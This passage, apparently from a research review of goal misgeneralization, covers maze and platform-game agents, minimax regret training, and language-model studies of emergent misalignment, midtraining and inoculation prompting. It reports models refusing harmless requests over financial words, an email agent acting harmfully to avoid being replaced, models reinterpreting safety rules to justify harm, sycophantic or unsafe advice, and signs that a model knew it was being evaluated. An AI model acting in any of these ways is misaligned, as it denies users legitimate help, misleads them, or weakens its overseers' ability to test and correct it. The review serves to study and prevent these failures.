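The correlation can even reverse, as it did on Waterbirds. Among Sagawa and colleagues' three main methods, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy, while group DRO had the lowest average and the highest worst-group accuracy. This doesn't contradict the finding that ordinary models often fall on a line, because the comparison is between different training methods, one of which used group labels to target worst-group accuracy directly. But someone choosing among the three by average accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on the background.

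Accuracy is a limited measure of goals mainly because different goals can earn the same score. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin in 5 per cent of ordinary levels can improve by getting better at jumping over pits and dodging monsters, whether it has learned to pursue the coin or the right-hand wall. Its higher score is a good reason to expect better jumping in the changed levels too, but if its goal is the wall, it will then reach the wall more reliably.

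## How much distinguishing data does training need?

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent loses no reward by ignoring the coin, because running to the wall collects it anyway. An obvious remedy is to add some levels with the coin elsewhere, and early experiments suggested that a few would be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, each with a different share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. A share of 2 per cent, or about 2,000 levels in their usual training set of 100,000, made the agents miss the coin far less often in the test. Larger shares helped further.

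Shah and colleagues instead varied how much of the level the coin could appear in, placing it at random between some starting point and the right-hand end. Agents trained only with coins in the last fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere.

In one of two less encouraging experiments, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner of a maze, and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though by then the corner was no longer a reliable guide to where the cheese was.

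Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster. The best policy is to gather shields while there are monsters and apples once they are gone. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Its training contained the information it needed, since it earned points for apples and never for shields, but an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in 25 steps. Training with episodes of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, solved the problem.

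### Rare levels and imperfect training

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a theory of when rare distinguishing levels are enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than some amount *C* short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training in it never penalises an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally.

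A level counts as distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal. Suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If walls cut off the corner, every policy does equally well on the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although some agents with the proxy goal would happen to get the cheese.

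A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when distinguishing levels make up a larger share of the distribution in use (β) than of the training distribution (α). The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Suppose the mouse gets 1 point for reaching the cheese and nothing for anything else, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always reaches the cheese averages 1. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce the mouse that always goes to the corner. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 per cent of levels after training, this mouse averages 0.1.

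The paper's first theorem generalises this example. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may produce any policy within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, then in use, one of those policies is optimal for the proxy goal and falls more than β × *C* short of the best return on the intended goal. The proof builds a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

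When α exceeds ε, the theorem no longer applies, but training can still accept a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels. The table shows how much such a policy can lose if ε is 0.02, β is 0.9, each failure loses 1 point, and the distinguishing levels encountered in use are of the same kinds as those in training.

| Share of distinguishing levels in training | Share of them the policy can fail | Average loss in use |
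|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 0.90 |
| 2% | All | 0.90 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.036 |

At 2 per cent and above, the loss is ε × β/α. The ratio β/α is the weight that the standard correction for covariate shift would give to a distinguishing level.

Underdetermination therefore comes in degrees. Friedl and colleagues' lemma covers the extreme case, in which no training situation separates the two goals. A single distinguishing level makes the proxy policy worse than the best one, but training rarely finds the exact best policy, so the frequency of such levels matters. This partly supports the view that familiarity protects a goal, but the agent has to be familiar with the distinguishing levels in particular. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels changes the training distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.02, but greatly changes what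 the agent does in levels where the coin has been moved.

The theorem shows only that training may return the proxy policy, not how likely this is.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the same weakness of averages in self-driving cars that learn to imitate human drivers. Suppose a hazard appears in one scene in 10,000 and human drivers always steer around it. A model that gives equal probability to steering around it and hitting it has a log loss of about 0.69 in that scene, which adds only 0.00007 to its average loss. Slightly better predictions of where people drive on an empty road could outweigh that, so the more dangerous model could have the better score.

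The proposed remedy is to give each requirement its own set of situations and its own limit on loss, so that good performance on routine roads can't compensate for hitting obstacles. As with group DRO, someone has to specify the groups first, which here means naming the hazards.

### Training against the worst case

The second theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* concerns minimax regret, a training objective that does not require anyone to specify the proxy goal. A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best achievable return. An adversary program is given the policy and chooses the mix of levels where the policy's average regret is highest. Training looks for the policy with the lowest regret against such an adversary.

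The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when the cheese is elsewhere within reach. The adversary would choose only levels where the cheese is elsewhere within reach, however rare they were in the original mix, so this mouse's worst-case regret is 1.

The theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return in use is within ε of the best, whatever mix of levels it meets. The proof has two steps. First, the policy's regret in use can't exceed its worst-case regret, because the adversary could have chosen the mix that occurs in use. Second, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. With an ε of 0.02, the mouse's average return is at most 0.02 points below the best possible, and this bound doesn't depend on the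 share α.

Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every mix of levels must satisfy the minimax regret condition. If the adversary fails to find the maximum, the possible loss grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The guarantee can weaken much more if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, because the adversary can always choose these levels. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in these levels can also have a regret of up to 0.5 in levels where the cheese is in plain view, without raising its worst-case regret. The researchers suggest that a refined rule that also reduces regret in the remaining levels could fix this.

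A simpler idea is to train for the highest return in the worst levels, without comparing that return with what was achievable. This fails because the worst levels include impossible ones. If walls surround the cheese, every policy scores 0, and the agent learns nothing from the level. The researchers tried this in their corner maze, and in most runs about 80 per cent of the levels that the adversary kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. An adversary that measures regret accurately avoids this problem because impossible levels have zero regret.

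### Experiments in three mazes

The researchers tested both objectives in three small maze games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1 for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mix. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

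| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish in separate random places | 1% |
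| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels but pursued the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones.

When 1 per cent of the levels in the corner maze had the cheese in a random place, an agent would have met roughly 16,000 such levels, since a run of 200 million steps, in episodes of up to 128 steps, covers about 1.6 million levels. It still learned to go to the corner. The agents also got new levels in every batch, so they could not have simply memorised the exceptions, as the Waterbirds network presumably did.

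The amount of distinguishing data that training needs for a given goal depends on how strongly the learner favours the proxy. The agents in Cheese on a Dish receive the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers used one grid for each, even ordinary training was fairly robust with small shares of distinguishing data. Adding more grids for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail. Differences in how strongly the learner favours the proxy may partly explain why 2 per cent made such a difference in CoinRun but would not have been enough in the corner maze, though the games also differ in many other ways.

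Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1 per cent, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the optimum and reduce ε. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

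Those methods approximate the adversary with a stored buffer of 4,096 levels. One of them, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between two steps. First it samples new levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. Then it trains the agent on levels from the buffer and updates the estimates. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it trains on and considers adding the edited levels to the buffer. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse but never the cheese or the dish, so ACCEL could make variants of distinguishing levels it had already found but could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

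In most cases, both methods trained on distinguishing levels much more often than these levels appeared in the original mix. In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1 per cent of the mix, and some needed fewer. ACCEL was the most robust when it had exact regret values, which the researchers obtained by solving each maze with a separate program. It was then very robust in all three games at every share above zero that they tried. At the lowest of these shares, random sampling would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run on either cheese maze.

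Neither method could find distinguishing levels when the mix contained none. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure, even though the mix still contained none.

The researchers tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing data made the agents reliable in more positions, but some agents still failed to get the cheese in particular places. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run, because estimating regret required playing extra levels.

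### Estimating regret

Exact regret is rarely available because calculating it requires knowing the best possible return. The estimate used in these experiments compared the agent's current average return in a level with the highest return it had ever achieved there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, since each chest needs a key. But it is much more likely to run into three chests by luck when there are ten of them. Suppose an agent opens two chests on average in both kinds of level, but its best result is three in a level with many chests and two in a level with few. Its estimated regret is then 1 in the level with many chests and 0 in the level with few, although its true regret is about the same in both. The adversary therefore wrongly keeps the level with many chests, and ACCEL's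 edits make the mistake worse by filling the buffer with similar levels.

This weakness matters particularly when the agent has learned a wrong goal. If a mouse always went to the corner and never touched the cheese, its best and average returns would both be 0, so its estimated regret would also be 0. The method relies on the agent sometimes achieving the intended goal by accident or while exploring.

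*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimating regret a fundamental challenge and says it can also draw training towards levels where the agent does badly only because of randomness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only path, so the agent must first fetch a key. Mazes with the only path blocked are the hardest, and they are rare among random mazes. Estimating regret from the best return so far tends to miss them, because the agent seldom succeeds in them even once.

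Their alternative takes the point in an attempt that the agent's critic rated most promising and compares that rating with how the attempt went from there. A large drop suggests the agent could have done better. This comparison improved every method they tried it with. They also built a generator that adds each part of a maze only when the agent is about to see it. The generator helped most in large mazes, where random sampling seldom produces useful levels.

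These tests measured skill, and it is unclear whether the new estimate would help with wrong goals. The critic in CoinRun did not respond to the coin, so it might not count a missed coin as a lost opportunity. Mead and colleagues also give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting time on impossible mazes. That rule would also discard the levels in which an agent always pursues the wrong goal.

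### Access to the right levels and the right reward

Designers can use minimax regret training without knowing the proxy goal or recognising a distinguishing level, but they must be able to train in the levels the adversary finds, which usually requires a simulator or a model that generates environments. The guarantee covers only the levels that the simulator can produce. In the corner maze, the cheese's position was one of the settings that defined a level. If the simulator had always put the cheese in the corner, going there would have had no regret in any level, so even a perfect adversary would have found nothing wrong. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety as a core difficulty, and point out that designers often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

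Training levels don't need to cover every variation equally, however. In another test, the researchers let the cheese move only within a square around the corner during training. Ordinary training did badly for every square size they tried, but in some cases the regret-based methods produced agents that found the cheese anywhere in the maze.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This excludes the cases that Friedl and colleagues studied, in which the evaluator's feedback can't separate the two goals. The assumption is also hard to meet in other cases, because designers are most likely to make mistakes about rare situations, which they have thought about least. Suppose a bug gives the mouse its point for reaching the dish in one level in 100,000. The bug would hardly affect ordinary training. But a mouse that went for the cheese would have high regret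 in that level, so the adversary would select that level repeatedly and train the mouse to go to the dish there.

The researchers argue that their approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or constructing rare levels in which the agent goes wrong. Such an adversary would also be better at finding levels in which the reward is wrong.

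## How language models resolve ambiguous training

Nearly all the evidence on wrong goals so far comes from small agents in mazes and platform games. Researchers disagree about how much of it applies to language models, which learn differently. Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining) and then train it to behave as an assistant (post-training). The pretraining text contains a great deal about what people usually want. That could help the model learn the intended goal when post-training fits several goals, but it could also introduce competing goals that the developers never considered.

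### A needless question

An early test used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues put ten worked examples in its prompt instead of training it for the task. In each example, a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3. The computer asks the user for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer.

When new expressions had one or three unknowns, the model asked for the right values and then answered, but when they had none, it asked needless questions. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user had replied.

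Two rules fit all ten examples: "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer". They differ only when nothing is unknown. The model could still do arithmetic and question the user, so its failure resembles the one in CoinRun.

It's less clear that the example counts against statistical distance. The examples in the prompt have two unknowns, so an expression with none is two steps away from them, while expressions with one or three are only one step away. Shah and colleagues tested at most three unknowns. Four would be a better test, because it is also two steps away but the two rules give the same result there.

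The prompt also told the model to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables. So the prompt as a whole favoured the intended rule, but the model followed the pattern of the examples over the instruction.

Plaut wrote that, to his knowledge, researchers had demonstrated goal misgeneralization only in video games. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the paper he cited, by Shah and colleagues, includes an example with the language model Gopher. His related claim that he knew of no systematic study in language models is more defensible. The Gopher example uses only one arithmetic prompt, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

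Their other language-model case may not be a failure of generalization. InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of it. But the people who judged its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they preferred harmful answers like this one, the fault lay in the feedback.

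Plaut also explains that a systematic study would be difficult because it would have to define the training distribution, and developers rarely publish their enormous pretraining datasets. A researcher could use post-training data alone, but a situation that is new relative to that data may still be familiar from pretraining.

### Narrow training with broad effects

More recent experiments study the question through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) classes both this effect and goal misgeneralization as forms of unintended generalization. The CoinRun agent received correct rewards, whereas these models learn from examples of bad behaviour. Their training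 is still ambiguous, because a set of unsafe answers to medical questions fits both "give unsafe medical advice" and "give unsafe advice".

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers, then measured how far the behaviour spread. The unsafe training data covered either medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself and social advice. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the behaviour.

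The researchers then compared the rate of bad answers on the training topic with the rate on each new topic, using the same probit scale as the earlier work on image classifiers. The points again fell close to a line. R² was 0.97 for models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, and at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of topics in their main comparison. Training longer or with a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line. When a model gave fewer unsafe answers on new topics, it was mainly because it had learned less from the training topic.

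The line predicted behaviour less reliably for models that were not used to fit it. Predicting each model from the other four gave a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. Fitting the line also requires measurements of both topics in several models, so the method can't predict behaviour in a kind of situation that nobody has tested.

When Mukherjee and colleagues let fine-tuning change only three neighbouring layers, unsafe behaviour spread less if those layers were near the output. For the medical and do-it-yourself pair, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. If both lines pass through the point where 16 per cent of answers are unsafe on each topic, training that raises the medical rate to 84 per cent would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 60 per cent with the first three layers and about 40 per cent with the last three.

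Standard ways of restraining training had much less effect. In the largest of the five models, weight decay and low-rank updates changed the slopes by at most 0.13. Fine-tuning only the last three layers lowered the slopes by a median of 0.28 compared with fine-tuning the whole model. This is good evidence that the learner matters, because the examples were the same and only the part of the network being trained differed.

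Models that learned sycophancy from legal questions were about as sycophantic on questions about finance, security and sport, regardless of which layers had learned it. The training data was also consistent with flattering only people who ask about the law, but the models behaved as if they had learned to flatter people in general.

### A few words or a new topic

A change of topic alters most of the words in a conversation, but it had little effect on the models' sycophancy. Much smaller changes can have large effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered the question "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the form of the question seems to have triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

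Other models made similar mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", citing the financial vocabulary. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. GPT-5.1 responded with computer code to a few everyday sentences that began with "if".

Murray and colleagues attribute these failures to how developers assemble post-training data. Developers combine many sets of examples, each intended to teach one behaviour, and each set has accidental regularities. If the requests for code happen to use unusually formal language, a model may learn to write code whenever the language is formal. The examples show that a behaviour should occur, but they rarely show where it should stop. The intended behaviour is again underdetermined, because the examples can fit both "write code when the user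 needs it" and "write code when the request is formally worded".

The researchers built a search program to find such cases. It starts with a description of a failure and a list of features a prompt might have, such as being in Russian. It combines up to five features into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and has another model score the answer from 0 to 100. Features that occur in high-scoring prompts become more likely to be chosen in the next round. A typical search has about 20 rounds of 360 prompts each.

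For each model and each kind of failure, the researchers then checked 75 of the prompts and answers from the searches. The six commercial models wrongly contradicted the user in between 9 and 52 per cent of the answers checked for that failure. Four of them refused harmless requests in 100 per cent of the answers checked for refusals, while Opus 4.5 did so in 1 per cent. These percentages measure how easily the search finds failures, not how often users encounter them.

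The failures did not depend on exact wording. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways without changing its substance, and collected 100 answers to each version. For most kinds of failure, the average rate stayed in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than with the original wording.

The researchers could trace many of Tülu 3's failures to specific patterns in its training data, all of which its developers had published. The patterns they studied also persisted after later reinforcement learning. For the commercial models, the researchers could only infer the cause from the behaviour.

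The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the usual division of test cases into familiar and unfamiliar is too coarse, because it matters how far a case lies from the training data and in which direction. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from examples with three to five tines. A fork with two tines may be familiar in its material, overall shape and lighting, but its number of tines is new. That feature helps make it a fork, so the network is likely to get it wrong.

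For the sycophantic models, a new topic was like new scenery in CoinRun, while for Sonnet 4.5, a few financial words were more like a moved coin. The comparison is loose because the two studies tested different models and behaviours. The post recommends adding both kinds of variety to training, including scenarios about important decisions, such as whether to help a user move the model's own weights outside its developer's control.

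### Documents that explain the examples

If a language model's fine-tuning is consistent with more than one goal, what the model read earlier might determine which goal it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the final fine-tuning. The researchers wrote two documents, each describing how a model should behave and why. Both contained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things.

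Researchers trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on many texts discussing the first document, and another copy on texts discussing the second. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the texts but not fine-tuned on the cheese chats showed the corresponding value less strongly.

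This is the clearest demonstration that earlier training can determine which goal a model adopts when later training is consistent with more than one. The result resembles that of the maze agents that kept their early preference for diamonds, except that the earlier training here used explanations instead of rewards.

The researchers also tested the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and has an opportunity to do something harmful to prevent this. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations of one question and one answer. With both the explanatory texts and the fine-tuning, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the texts, left the rates at 48 and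 14 per cent respectively.

Explanations also helped models apply explicit rules. After training on five rules without explanations, the first model reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases, and the second did so in 6 per cent. Adding the reasons behind each rule reduced these rates to 2 and 0 per cent, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length reduced them to 12 and 2 per cent. Reasons seem to rule out some readings that more detailed rules still allow.

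### OpenAI's less favourable result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and another on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. The documents included news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and each set contained about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

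All three copies then went through the same reasoning training, which covered mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out its usual safety training so that it would not hide or distort the documents' effect. The three copies ended up about equally capable.

| Evaluation | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents | Good-behaviour copy best, bad-behaviour copy worst |
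| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Same order, smaller differences |
| Chats about deception, blackmail, human well-being and other subjects | The two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both scored at least as well as the third copy |
| Tasks that the model carries out as an agent, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

The effect therefore weakened as the tests became less similar to the documents. Even on tests close to the documents, it was weaker than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who created the collection and reported alignment scores of about 75 per cent after good examples and 60 per cent after bad ones.

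Two of the chat tests were exceptions. The good-behaviour copy did better on a blackmail scenario, but the bad-behaviour copy did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. OpenAI has no good explanation for the second result. One hypothesis is that training on text about misbehaviour of any kind makes the subject more prominent for the model, so later training can teach it good behaviour more efficiently.

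The documents mostly didn't influence behavior in situations such as blackmail, which mathematics and coding exercises don't cover. This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the view that earlier training settles what later training leaves open, because the later training also affected behavior in most of these situations. On every chat test except blackmail, alignment scores improved during reinforcement learning, even though it contained no safety training. Developers therefore can't tell which questions later training leaves open just by looking at which subjects it covers.

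The two experiments also differ in whether the later training was ambiguous. In the cheese experiment, the fine-tuning examples had two possible explanations, and the earlier texts supplied one of them. In OpenAI's experiment, the later exercises contained no comparable ambiguity for the earlier documents to resolve. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AI systems, while the texts used by Li, Wichers and colleagues discussed how the model itself should behave.

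The amount of later training may matter too. When Li, Wichers and colleagues increased their fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning one of their models with written reasoning eventually worked about as well without the explanatory texts as with them. By then both versions took almost no harmful actions, so the test could no longer distinguish them, but the researchers acknowledge that the benefit of the texts may not survive heavy reasoning training.

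The results support a limited version of the historical view. Earlier training can determine which explanation a model adopts when several fit the later examples equally well. This is consistent with the behavioral selection model, which treats pretraining as a source of priors. There is much less evidence that earlier training determines how a model behaves in situations very different from both stages of training. OpenAI tested only one kind of document, inserted at one point in training, and its researchers suggest that more data, other kinds of document or earlier insertion might work better.

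### Signs of testing and supervision

Language models can also respond to signs of testing or supervision, as Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned model did, so two goals that produce the same behavior in every test may still produce different behavior in use. Plaut treats the end of supervision as a critical kind of distribution shift. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew when it was being evaluated. OpenAI had already cautioned in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

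### Deliberate differences between training and use

Developers sometimes deliberately train a model in one mode and deploy it in another, hoping that bad habits from the first mode won't carry over. In inoculation prompting, for example, they use training prompts that explicitly permit unwanted behavior, such as cheating on a coding test, and leave out that permission at deployment. Other methods add a steering vector (a fixed change to the network's internal activity) in only one mode, or follow ordinary training with a final round on honest answers.

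This approach is attractive because developers can't grade every answer correctly. A model trained long enough on their grades may learn to exploit their mistakes, but if it has never trained in its deployment mode, it has had no opportunity to learn to do so in that mode. It also doesn't need to behave well all the time in training, provided that it sometimes does and that the deployment mode reliably brings out the good behaviour.

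In ordinary training, a model produces answers, learns from their grades and is then deployed, all in the same mode. Splitting these roles between a training mode and a deployment mode has drawbacks. If the training mode produces the answers, they aren't the ones the deployed model would give, so their grades are less relevant to how it will behave. If the deployment mode produces the answers but the model learns from them in the training mode, it learns from behaviour it would not have produced in that mode, which can make training less effective. Making the two modes more different protects better against bad habits but makes useful skills less likely to carry over.

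Inoculation prompting depends on which of two rules the model learns. Training in which the model cheats with permission fits both "cheat" and "cheat when the prompt permits it". The rules first lead to different behavior in deployment, where the prompt doesn't permit cheating. The developers hope the model has learned the second rule.

A model may learn to show its good traits, as well as its bad ones, only when the training prompt is present. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines this in seven setups. In at least one, a change that brought back a wanted trait at test time also brought back more of the unwanted ones. The post warns that researchers can misread their results if they don't control for the difference between training and test prompts. Bad behaviour may fall only because the model no longer sees the prompt it associates with everything it learned.

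The tradeoff should be milder for a model that behaves well throughout training but may have learned the wrong goal. Developers could look for several changes to the network that each preserve its behaviour in training but alter it elsewhere, then choose among the resulting models. These models would all give the same answers in training, so the grades for those answers would stay relevant, but the developers would need other information to choose between the models.

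## Building safety checks when the rival goals are unknown

Testing for a wrong goal is easy in CoinRun because the rival goal, "go right", is already known. A designer who can't think of a rival goal doesn't know which situations to test, but a program may be able to find them. If the training data fit several goals, it should be possible to train several models that behave alike on those data and differently elsewhere. The inputs on which the models differ can then be used to distinguish between the goals, without anyone having to think of those inputs.

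### Models trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, apply this idea to image classifiers. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could rely on the animal and another on the background, and both would label every training photograph correctly. One labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which is right. The difficulty is getting both classifiers, and picking out that photograph, without knowing beforehand that the background matters.

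The DivDis method needs the labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. It uses one network with two or more output layers, called heads.

1. Each head learns to give the right label for the training examples.
2. On the unlabelled inputs, training penalises the mutual information between the heads' answers, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
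3. The program ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads disagree, and a person labels those at the top of the list.
4. The head that gets most of these right becomes the final model.

The second step penalizes mutual information between the two heads' answers because rewarding disagreement alone would not work. Both heads could look at the background and give opposite answers, so they would disagree on every new input while using the same feature. The penalty discourages this because each head's answer would completely determine the other's.

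Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the type of bird always matches the background in training. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8 per cent. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because both had learned to use the background. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent. So ordinarily trained copies of a model can agree with each other even when a deliberate search would find a rival goal.

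The search also reduces the number of labels needed. On the same data, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and in training a given digit always came with the same vehicle. One label was enough to identify the better head. Labelling inputs at random was less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels, by looking at which part of a training picture each head responds to. In this test, one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle.

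DivDis is not always the best choice. On a benchmark of celebrity photographs with an imperfect correlation, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. JTT, which uses group labels only for tuning, reached 81.1 per cent with those labels but only 40.6 per cent without them.

The unlabelled inputs must also include some in which the intended and rival features don't occur together. For Waterbirds, the inputs came from the benchmark's own validation set, which includes waterbirds on land. If every new photograph of a cow also had grass in it, the heads would have no inputs on which to make different predictions. Collecting inputs in which the rival feature varies separately is a much weaker requirement than naming that feature, since records of ordinary use may contain such inputs by chance.

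However, two heads may be too few. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) report that real image collections seem to contain many more than two features that predict the label. They train a larger set of models with a penalty that makes the input gradients of any two models point in unrelated directions. An input gradient describes how a model's output changes when each pixel changes slightly, so the penalty makes the models respond to different things in the same picture.

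Two models can satisfy this penalty alone without differing in a useful way. Images have so many pixels that the models can respond differently to patterns that never occur in photographs, yet give the same answer to every real image. Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty that keeps each model sensitive to the kinds of variation found in natural images. The method learns these kinds of variation from unlabelled pictures, ideally including some like those the model will be used on.

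In a task of answering questions about photographs, three models trained this way gave the same answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the picture. Teney and colleagues treat the number of models that satisfy the constraints as a sign of how much the data leave undetermined. They also stress that accuracy on data like the training data can't show which model to use. The choice has to be based on something else, such as labelled examples from the new setting or expert knowledge.

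### Disagreement as an alarm

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use disagreement between models to decide whether a deployed model can be trusted with a new batch of inputs. They call a covariate shift harmful if two or more models that do well on the training distribution are more likely to disagree on the new inputs than on the old ones. This definition is close to the underdetermination view, and it doesn't include how different the new inputs look.

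Their test, the Detectron, takes a batch of *n* unlabelled inputs.

1. It trains a copy of the model to keep giving the right answers on the training data and to give different answers from the original on the new inputs. Each new input has a weight of 1/(*n* + 1). With 20 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 20/21, which is less than getting one more training example right.
2. It sets aside the inputs on which the copy disagreed and trains another copy on the rest, up to a total of five. It then records the share of new inputs on which at least one copy disagreed with the original.
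3. It repeats the procedure 100 times with fresh batches from the old distribution, which shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.
4. It raises an alarm if the share for the new inputs is higher than 95 per cent of the shares for the old ones.

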